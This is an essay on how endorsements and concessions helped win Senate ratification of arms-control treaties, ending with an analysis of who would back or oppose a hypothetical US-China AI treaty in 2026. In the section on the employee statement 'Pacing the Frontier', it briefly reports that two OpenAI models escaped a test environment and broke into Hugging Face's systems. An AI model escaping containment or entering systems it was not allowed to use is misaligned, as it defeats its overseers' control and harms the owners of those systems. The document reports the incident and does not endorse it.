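Presidents made large concessions in all three successful campaigns, so a sceptic could argue that the concessions won the votes and the endorsements had no effect.

In 1963 President Kennedy accepted four "safeguards", including continued underground testing. Krepon credits them with overcoming Republican leader Everett Dirksen's reservations. But the safeguards also helped win the military chiefs' endorsement, which other senators could cite.

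In 1997 the White House opened negotiations with 12 proposed conditions and ended up with 28. It also agreed to merge three agencies into the State Department, seek the Senate's consent for changes to two older arms treaties, and give Jesse Helms's committee a say over the payment of American debts to the United Nations. Lott boasted that Republicans had won 28 of the 33 conditions they asked for and all three of their "side issues". Dole cited the conditions when he changed sides, and his endorsement probably made them seem more significant than they were.

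In 2010 President Obama promised $80 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons and the plants that maintain them, and raised this to about $85 billion after the November elections. Five Republican former secretaries of state then cited that money as one reason they supported New START. Their article presented the treaty and the funding as a package to senators who might otherwise have seen only a treaty that cut weapons.

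The reasons that seven of the 13 Republican supporters gave in 2010 do not support one explanation over the other. Three mentioned both the weapons plants and the views of outside figures, two mentioned only the outside figures, one mentioned only the plants, and one mentioned neither. For at least the three who mentioned both, it may be a mistake to choose between the money and the endorsers.

Krepon, writing soon after the New START vote, also credited both. He said retired Republican officials had provided "just enough anchor" for senators of their party, but he listed them fourth, after the White House, the secretaries of state and defence, and the treaty's leaders in the Senate. The order is weak evidence of each group's influence, because Krepon was a long-standing advocate of arms control and his list was a set of compliments.

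### Why a bought endorsement can still persuade

The fullest academic treatment of this question is *The Ratification Premium*, by the political scientists Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018). (Sarah Kreps is a different person from Michael Krepon.) They start from the old saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that voters and politicians trust a hawk more than a dove to make peace with an enemy. They argue that a dove can also get a treaty approved but has to make more concessions to do so, and they call these extra concessions the "ratification premium".

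Their argument rests on a mathematical model. Suppose the United States spends a share *m* of its resources on the military and the other country spends *f*. An American politician's satisfaction is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*).

The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of international influence, which depends on how its military effort compares with the other side's. The number *g* measures how much the politician cares about that influence, so a hawk has a higher *g* than a dove.

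For example, suppose both countries spend 25 per cent, and a treaty would cut both to 15 per cent. The other country may honour the treaty or secretly keep spending 25 per cent. The table gives the results for a dovish president whose *g* is 0.64 and a more hawkish senator whose *g* is 1. The numbers are invented, but the formula comes from the model.

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
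|---|---|---|---|
| President (*g* = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Senator (*g* = 1) | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.225 |

The president is better off with the treaty even if the other country cheats, because he wants to spend less on the military anyway, but the senator is worse off with it in that case. The senator therefore learns nothing when this president says the treaty is safe, since the president would want it either way. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, made much the same complaint in 2010, saying that an administration that wanted to abolish nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively.

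With these numbers, the senator should vote yes if he thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the other country will comply. An endorsement matters only if it raises his estimate from below 20 per cent to above it. A senator whose estimate is already well above 20 per cent doesn't need the endorsement, and one who deeply distrusts the other country may stay below that threshold whatever he hears.

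In the model, the endorser is another senator, a specialist who knows whether the other country will comply and who is at least as wary of cheating as his colleagues. He may also want to deny the president a victory. Suppose that he has the same *g* as the first senator and that defeating the treaty is worth 0.15 to him. If the other country will comply, a concession worth 0.05 is enough to win him over. If it will cheat, he needs 0.175. His colleagues can see what he got, so if he accepted the smaller concession, they can infer that the treaty is safe, even though he received something for his support.

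This is a clever answer to the sceptic, because it means a side deal and an endorsement can be two stages of the same process. The president makes a concession to one respected hawk, whose support then brings in others who got nothing. It also explains why arms control groups impress so few doubtful senators. These groups would support almost any treaty, so senators learn little from their support.

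The model fits outside endorsers less well. A retired general has no vote to trade and may not have seen recent intelligence. Senators can still learn from his support if they know he would have opposed a bad treaty, which is why James Schlesinger's testimony for New START was more informative than another Democrat's. But the model doesn't show how much a senator should learn from such an endorser. It also assumes that senators can judge whether the price was right, when in practice they could hardly tell whether $85 billion was the price of support for a safe treaty or a dangerous one.

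### Four treaties compared

Kreps and colleagues test the argument on two pairs of nuclear treaties, each with one Republican president and one Democrat. The first pair is SALT I, the arms limitation agreements that Richard Nixon signed in 1972, and SALT II, which Jimmy Carter signed in 1979. Nixon's agreements passed the Senate with two votes against. He promised the military new weapons, but he had wanted them anyway.

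Carter had a much harder time. A November 1978 memo to the White House estimated that he would have to win 20 of the 24 undecided senators. To please Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat who had been an important supporter of the 1963 test ban, Carter put Jackson's protégé, Edward Rowny, on the negotiating team. But Rowny, the general who would later help change Dole's mind about chemical weapons, resigned just before the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

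The White House then courted Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom colleagues trusted on military matters. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. Carter resisted for months, then announced an increase of around 4 per cent on 12 December 1979. Nunn was not fully satisfied but was reportedly leaning towards supporting the treaty. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on SALT II. Dan Caldwell, whose history of the debate Kreps and colleagues use, believes the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in August.

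The serving military chiefs supported SALT II throughout the hearings, but their support was not enough to secure ratification. Nunn's support might have been enough, but the Senate never voted on the treaty, so nobody can check whether his colleagues would have followed him.

The second pair is the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and New START, whose terms were broadly similar. John Kerry called the Moscow Treaty as flimsy as any the Senate had considered, yet it passed with no votes against and no major concession from President Bush. New START drew 26 votes against, even after President Obama made concessions worth $85 billion. The comparison is suggestive, but Russia invaded Georgia between the two treaties, and New START contained new inspection rules that senators could dispute.

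New START also departs from the model because Jon Kyl, whom Republicans had in effect deputised to bargain for them, declined to support the treaty. The administration had contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010, and Alexander said of him that "when he talks, we listen". Alexander voted for the treaty anyway. Obama left the money in place and found another Republican endorser, Bob Corker of Tennessee. The money may therefore have won some votes directly, without a leading hawk to vouch for the treaty.

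Kreps and colleagues say that officials also looked for prominent endorsers outside the Senate after Kyl withdrew. Much of that work was already done, since Schlesinger, James Baker and Brent Scowcroft had all testified by June. Kreps and colleagues conclude that the money and the endorsers together "seemed to produce a tipping point", which is suitably cautious. A model can show that an explanation makes sense, and case studies can show events that fit it, but neither can establish how many of the 13 Republicans would have voted no without endorsements from the former secretaries of state.

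### Party and polarisation

Votes on many treaties give a rougher but broader test. The table shows how Republican senators voted on nine treaties. Most of the percentages come from Kreps and colleagues, but those for the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START are calculated from the roll calls.

| Treaty | Year of Senate vote | Party of president who signed | Republicans voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
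| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Democrat | 76% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Republican | 98% |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 1988 | Republican | 91% |
| START I | 1992 | Republican | 88% |
| START II | 1996 | Republican | 91% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Republican | 53% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1999 | Democrat | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003 | Republican | 100% |
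| New START | 2010 | Democrat | 33% |

The treaties with the most elaborate endorsement campaigns rank near the bottom in Republican support. Presidents organised those campaigns because Republican votes were scarce, so the low support is not evidence that endorsements drive Republicans away. Nobody needed to recruit Powell for the Moscow Treaty, which the Senate was going to approve unanimously. A simple comparison across treaties therefore cannot measure what endorsers contribute.

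The signing president's party is clearly correlated with the size of the Republican vote, but its effect on whether a treaty succeeds is less certain. Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, all of which were approved. Democrats signed six, two of which, SALT II and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, failed. If party made no difference, there would still be a one-in-seven chance that both failures were treaties signed by Democrats. Kreps and colleagues note that the difference in success rates is not statistically significant.

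Party can't fully explain the Republican votes either. The first President Bush signed both START II and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Senate voted on both under Clinton, 15 months apart. Republican support was 91 per cent for START II and 53 per cent for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Polarisation between the parties is the more worrying trend for anyone planning a campaign. In 1963 about three quarters of Republican senators voted for a Democratic president's treaty. In 2010 a third did, even though every living Republican former secretary of state supported that year's treaty. Krepon noted that the Senate had never before approved a treaty by two thirds against the wishes of both the minority leader and his deputy. He called the Republicans who made this possible "a dwindling breed".

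In the model, polarisation increases the concessions needed to win an endorsement and reduces the arms cuts a Democratic president can get approved. A senator who opposes a treaty to hurt the president behaves just like a more hawkish one, so nobody can tell his motive from his vote. Retired generals may be able to reassure a sincere hawk about Russian cheating, but this does not address the motive of a partisan, who might have voted no even if he trusted the Russians completely. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to respond by making more agreements that do not need the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

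### Persuading voters and persuading senators

Endorsements could also work indirectly, by changing what voters think, which could then influence senators. Researchers can test the first step with a survey experiment. They describe a treaty to one randomly chosen group, give another the same description but add that retired generals support the treaty, and compare the answers. But this shows only what people say immediately after hearing about an endorsement, and in a real campaign most people may never hear about it. Researchers also can't randomly assign endorsements to senators, who have staff, party leaders and campaign donors to consider.

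Former officials' endorsements of New START probably did not win over many senators by first changing public opinion. A Pew survey in December 2010, cited by Kreps and colleagues, found majority support for the treaty, but 52 per cent of respondents had heard only a little about it and 31 per cent had heard nothing. By then, former officials had been endorsing it for more than seven months.

Senators also take cues. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, told a reporter during the SALT II debate that the subject hurt your head and that most senators had no time to become experts, "so you look around for somebody you can trust". He was explaining why Nunn mattered. Alexander was talking about Kyl, and the Republicans who kept Clinton waiting in 1997 were watching Lott. All three were fellow senators, whom their colleagues knew well and would have to work with after the vote. Voinovich is the clearest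 example of a senator who looked outside the Senate. He consulted Powell, Condoleezza Rice and others before he made up his mind about New START.

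## Who would campaign for or against an AI treaty today?

The two-thirds rule would also apply to a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), which here means a binding agreement between countries to limit or inspect the development of the most advanced systems. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at their summits in 2026 but had announced no treaty by late November. The Biden administration signed a Council of Europe convention on AI in 2024, but that convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful a system a company may build.

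A ratification campaign is hypothetical, but many of the people who would take part in one have already taken sides on AI rules. Most were talking about domestic laws or international cooperation in general, and someone who favours either might still oppose a particular treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump received Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House in September 2026, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official statements. They match closely, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. Both sides promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other.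 Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the plan in more detail on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

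Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not describe any way to check that either side kept its word. The promise concerns how armed forces use AI, so it does not limit what companies can train.

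BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports that the leaders agreed to basic safety limits. It does not say what those limits are, and the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried does not mention them, so the claim needs caution. Officials still had to settle the details of even the incident channel, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, an article in the Brazilian news magazine Veja.

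Xi asked in Shenzhen for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump told the other leaders at the same gathering that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In Veja's longer version of the speech, he calls for caution about AI's drawbacks and then promises to block any "globalist" regulation.

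A treaty has to come from the president, so Trump's opposition matters more at present than any senator's. He rejects control of AI by an international body, which most proposals for an AI treaty would involve, but he does not object to government control as such. In June his Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company briefly withdrew them. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models.

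The two presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs still unsettled. Computer chips are another source of friction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips, and Beijing objected.

### What the developers have proposed

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published more about international rules than its rivals have, and its emphasis has shifted over the year.

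On 13 May Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would support a world governing body for AI, led by the United States and with China as a member. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) noted that he spoke hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing. On 8 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that the body should enable the world to act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable existing systems. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, had made a similar statement the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

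Altman then wrote in the Financial Times on 1 July that the United States should lead a forum to set standards and analyse risks. The forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that followed its rules. He offered three models: aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

Those models have different legal foundations. The atomic agency exists because of a treaty that the Senate approved in 1957, and the main international aviation body is also based on a treaty. International banking standards bind a country only once it writes them into its own rules. Altman could get something like the banking standards without a Senate vote, while inspectors with a legal right of entry would probably require one. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set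 global AI standards* (2026) pointed out that inspection would also be harder than in his examples. Inspectors can look at an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but developers train models inside data centres, where outsiders can see very little.

By September, OpenAI was pressing hardest for domestic action. In his 9 September essay *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He also wanted developers to start on voluntary standards at once. For the rest of the world, he proposed "compatible international approaches" to measuring what AI can do and deciding when to slow or stop. Two countries could have compatible approaches by passing similar laws, without any agreement between them. Neither this essay nor Altman and Pachocki's mentions a treaty.

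Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also wants binding rules at home. In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes political institutions as very slow. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified outsiders to test advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed.

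The worry that institutions move too slowly applies especially to treaties. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four years after the United States signed it, and negotiators had taken far longer to write it.

Amodei's international proposal differed from OpenAI's on the most important point, whether to include China. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in France on 17 June, he suggested cooperation on access to the most advanced models and on trade in chips. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that, according to a CNBC source, he wanted to leave China out. If this single anonymous account is accurate, Amodei was describing a group of friendly countries, which a president could largely arrange through export controls. Such a group might help its members stay ahead of China, but it could not slow AI worldwide,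 because China would have made no commitments.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, attended the same lunch. PYMNTS reported that all three companies called for a US-led coalition to set standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer only with changes that would let governments and civic groups help write the standards and provide some means of enforcing them.

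OpenAI and Anthropic thus support mandatory rules in their own country and looser cooperation abroad, which falls short of supporting a treaty. In 1997 the chemical industry endorsed a finished treaty that specified how many days' notice a plant would get before an inspection. No AI developer has yet had to say whether it would accept such terms.

### Pacing the Frontier

The developers came closest to a joint position on 28 July 2026, when more than a thousand of their employees published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), gives the full text.

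The statement begins with the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then do much of the work of designing their successors, and progress might exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may therefore need to slow down to gain time, but no company or country wants to do so alone, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. The signers ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

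Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to two players who would both do better if they cooperated, but who are each tempted to let the other go first. A developer that paused alone would lose customers and staff to the others, and the danger would remain. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to want a government to bind them all. Another reason, mentioned by Geoff Penington, who signed at OpenAI, is that competitors who agree among themselves to hold back may break antitrust law.

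The timing was partly the result of an accident that OpenAI had just disclosed, in which two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes widespread alarm inside the companies.

The number of signatures depends on the day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an online copy of the list made on the first day, has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Thezvi gives 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison later quoted 1,324. Andrew Trask's percentages are approximate because he compared the signatures on the first evening with each company's workforce on LinkedIn.

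| Employer | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 96 per cent of these employees had not signed, but the statement was only hours old and many of them probably don't work on frontier models. The senior signers are more impressive. They include Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, Pachocki and the chief research officer at OpenAI, the chief scientist at Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Sixty-two of the first day's signers worked for Meta. Thezvi noted that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent.

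OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said simply that it supported the petition. OpenAI was more guarded. It said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Thezvi's account the next day mentioned no endorsement from Google or Meta.

The signers could agree because the request is modest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the statement does not call for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to did not want one. Thezvi, who admires the statement, thinks it attracted so many people because they could sign without deciding whether it was time to slow down.

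The signatories' individual comments show how much the wording left open. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who signed as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination", which sounds much like arms control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. A treaty would have to specify what to limit and when, so some of the people who signed together in July could end up on opposite sides.

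Others thought the statement was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI likely to kill everyone, criticized it for "softpedaling". He objected especially to the passages on security measures and oversight, because they suggest that familiar methods could contain a machine much smarter than its makers. People who agree with him might reject a treaty that only slowed development, but they might later support one. The peace group SANE rejected a partial test ban in 1961, and its co-chairman campaigned for one two years later.

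### Rivals, open models and chips

Critics of these proposals suspect that the large developers want rules that keep competitors out. Donald Rumsfeld said the same about large chemical companies in 1997. The suspicion has some logic in AI, because the leading companies would keep their advantage if governments froze frontier development. Altman's forum would also decide who gets access to advanced AI, which companies like his would supply.

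Lehane answers that safety requirements should apply only to the handful of rich laboratories that build the most capable systems. Start-ups, small developers and most researchers would be exempt, so OpenAI would carry more of the burden than its smaller critics. He adds that stronger public rules would reduce the power of companies that now largely regulate themselves. The exemption answers any complaint from small firms about paperwork. It does less for an ambitious newcomer, which would lose the exemption when it caught up with the leaders, just as it began to threaten them.

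Developers of open-weight models have a different reason to worry. They publish the numerical settings that make a model work, so anyone can download, run and alter it, and nobody can recall it afterward. A treaty that limited what AI could do would have to specify whether companies could still publish their most capable models, and strict rules could end part of these developers' business.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, have both tried to reassure open-weight developers. OpenAI's Lehane wrote that frontier safety should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and the company has signed a letter supporting open models. According to Willison, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open models. But Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one company trains its model on the output of another's. Its assurance might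 therefore not satisfy open-weight developers that rely on distillation.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would have a lot of money at stake. Many ideas for verifying a treaty depend on counting or limiting chips, because chips are easier to find than software. A cap would presumably reduce Nvidia's sales, but an agreement with China might also lead Washington to relax its export controls. Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best one China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. Nvidia could therefore gain or lose from a treaty, much as the chemical industry in 1993 could hope for freer trade from a treaty that also regulated it. New leadership would decide the company's position, since Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive shortly before the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,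 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### An admiral, a friar and conservative broadcasters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence here means a system that would outperform people at almost every mental task, which is the usual meaning in the field and narrower than Trump's. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. AI Safety Newsletter called the signers a bipartisan coalition and put their number at over 50,000.

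Some of the signatories would have fit easily into the campaigns of 1963 or 1997. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under two presidents. Susan Rice was national security adviser to President Obama. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar, has advised the Vatican on AI. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed, and they have an audience among Republican voters that no arms control group has had.

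A campaign for an AI treaty could use such people as endorsers, though each has limits. Retired commanders were persuasive about chemical weapons because they knew from experience what an army could do without. Mullen has no comparable experience of superintelligence, because it does not exist. He could speak with authority on the narrower question of whether American forces would be safer if China accepted the same limits. He is also only one former chairman, while the 1997 list had seventeen retired commanders.

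The conservatives agreed to a prohibition, but the statement leaves open who would enforce it. One of Beck's listeners might support stopping superintelligence but object to foreign inspectors in Texas. Many Republican senators felt that way about the Law of the Sea Convention. To campaign for a treaty, Bannon and Beck would also have to oppose Trump, unless he changed his mind about international rules.

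It is easy to sign a general statement. Three retired officers opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1996 and supported it seven months later, even though they could already read its text when they opposed it.

Ordinary campaigners have started writing to Congress. After the July statement, volunteers circulated a model letter asking members to support it. Campaigners were advised not to worry about the policy details because, with no bill to vote on, congressional staff would probably add their message to a tally of people in favour of regulating AI. In 1963, the Federation of American Scientists had the more demanding aim of getting a senator's commitment on a particular treaty.

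Far more people have organised against data centres, the buildings full of chips where developers train and run their models. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them. Local opponents may be worried about electricity bills, noise or farmland, and an international treaty would help with these only if it also slowed construction. Some supporters of the July statement are wary of being associated with opponents of data centres. Thezvi complains that critics try to discredit the statement by lumping the two groups together.

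### What the pollsters asked

Voters had become hostile to AI by the 2026 elections. Two thirds of respondents in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* found that 56 per cent considered AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote.

Neither result directly measures views on a treaty. Someone who fears losing her job could give the same answers as someone who fears extinction. The second question also combined AI with data centres, so its results can't separate people worried about the technology from people worried about a nearby data centre.

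In 1997 two polls produced opposite majorities on the Chemical Weapons Convention because their sponsors described it differently. Pollsters could easily do the same with an AI treaty. Most people would probably favour an agreement to stop any country from building machines that nobody can control, but many of them might oppose one that let foreign officials inspect American companies while China cheated in secret. Both descriptions could refer to the same treaty, so readers would learn more about the sponsor than about public opinion from a pollster's choice between them.

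The exit polls suggest that an AI treaty would get more attention than its predecessors. When the Senate was about to vote on New START, 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Such indifference is hard to imagine about AI, which most voters say affected their choice, so a senator could not count on an AI treaty failing unnoticed.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Much of the industry's political money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Two rival networks dominated AI-related election spending in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit and Stan.

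| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

A tracker run by the writer Molly White, which Stan cites, gives a lower total of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The sources probably counted different things, since a network's own figure may include money not spent on advertisements in federal races. Either way, the sums were large for a single issue but not exceptional. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million, and Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections as a whole.

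Of the candidates Leading the Future backed, 85 per cent won, compared with 59 per cent of Public First's, but many of Leading the Future's were going to win anyway. Stan, citing WIRED, says it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It did badly in close contests. Its Republican arm spent more than $500,000 on each of two House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost. Most of Public First's Republican candidates also lost, in a year when Democrats were winning almost everywhere. It had more success with Democrats, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state laws on AI.

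The two networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

Senate races matter most for a treaty, but they received only a small part of the spending. In September Leading the Future announced $2 million for Republican candidates in Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million on one of them, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. (NDTV Profit puts the figure at over $4.1 million.) Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Republicans also did badly elsewhere, so AI may have had little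 to do with the result. Even so, Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign" (quoted in Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

The industry's donors began to have doubts before election day. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million, following protests from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs changed tactics in response to hostility from both parties. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

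Brockman's donations make it harder to say where OpenAI stands. In September the company was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules while its president was one of the largest donors to a network that wanted light ones. The company and the network both favour a national law, so their positions can be reconciled, but a senator might reasonably ask which position OpenAI would fund if a treaty came to a vote.

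The elections are poor evidence of how either network would treat a treaty, because neither campaigned on one. They mainly disagreed about whether federal law should override state law, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Candidates also did not always agree with the donors who backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state regulation that its donors opposed. One of its main beneficiaries in Congress, Ben McAdams of Utah, wants federal guardrails and has warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

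Leading the Future intends to spend again in the 2028 elections. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told supporters of AI regulation that they cannot pass it without 60 votes in the Senate. A treaty would need 67 if every senator voted, so a network that wanted to stop one would need only 34 senators to vote against it.

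## Would AI developers' support help an AI treaty, and could their opposition sink it?

AI developers could help a treaty most before any vote, by showing that inspectors can check a data centre without exposing its secrets. Their endorsement would probably sway fewer senators than the chemical industry's did in 1997, because the companies disagree with one another and critics in Washington already suspect their motives. Their opposition would hurt a treaty more than their support would help it, and they could do most of the damage while diplomats were still negotiating.

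### Chemical companies and AI developers

Researchers who design AI treaties often borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studies 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties. It proposes an AI inspectorate modelled, "especially for industry participation", on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention's inspections.

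They also point out where the comparison fails. AI changes so fast that inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, while most of the chemical inspection procedures from 1997 still apply. Developers could also hire away the best inspectors, since the OPCW pays its inspectors $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Their third difference, that sarin has no civilian use while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, is less convincing because chemical inspectors also visit plants that make ordinary products. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes a closer comparison, between computing power and the ingredients of poison gas, many of which have legitimate uses.

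These works are about inspections. The two industries differ more in their business interests.

| | Chemical companies, 1997 | AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the treaty would limit | Poison gas, which American companies no longer made | Larger models, the industry's next main product |
| Cost of staying outside | Up to $600 million a year in sales, by the industry's estimate | None yet, because no treaty exists to restrict trade |
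| Part in designing inspections | Advised diplomats from 1978 and hosted trials | Voluntary safety tests of models, which is a different task |
| Unity | Main trade associations in favour, some smaller firms opposed | Divided over open-weight models and over who should regulate |
| Foreign rivals | Had to accept controls that American companies already faced | Would face the same cap if China joined, but American companies would lose their lead |
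| Whether people believed its support | Critics suspected big business, but 29 Republicans voted yes | Critics suspect an attempt to shut out competitors |

The Chemical Weapons Convention required companies to do paperwork and accept inspections, but it let them keep making nearly everything they sold. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international affairs, argues that the chemical industry has much to gain from preventing any use of chemical weapons. An AI developer would also gain from preventing an AI disaster, but a limit on training would stop it from making its next product.

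The sums at stake are also larger. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI with CFCs, the gases that governments agreed to phase out to protect the ozone layer. The market for CFCs was then about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. The real gap is much smaller than 400 to one, because the CFC figure measures sales and the Nvidia figure measures share value. Scher's own rough guess works out at about 30 to one.

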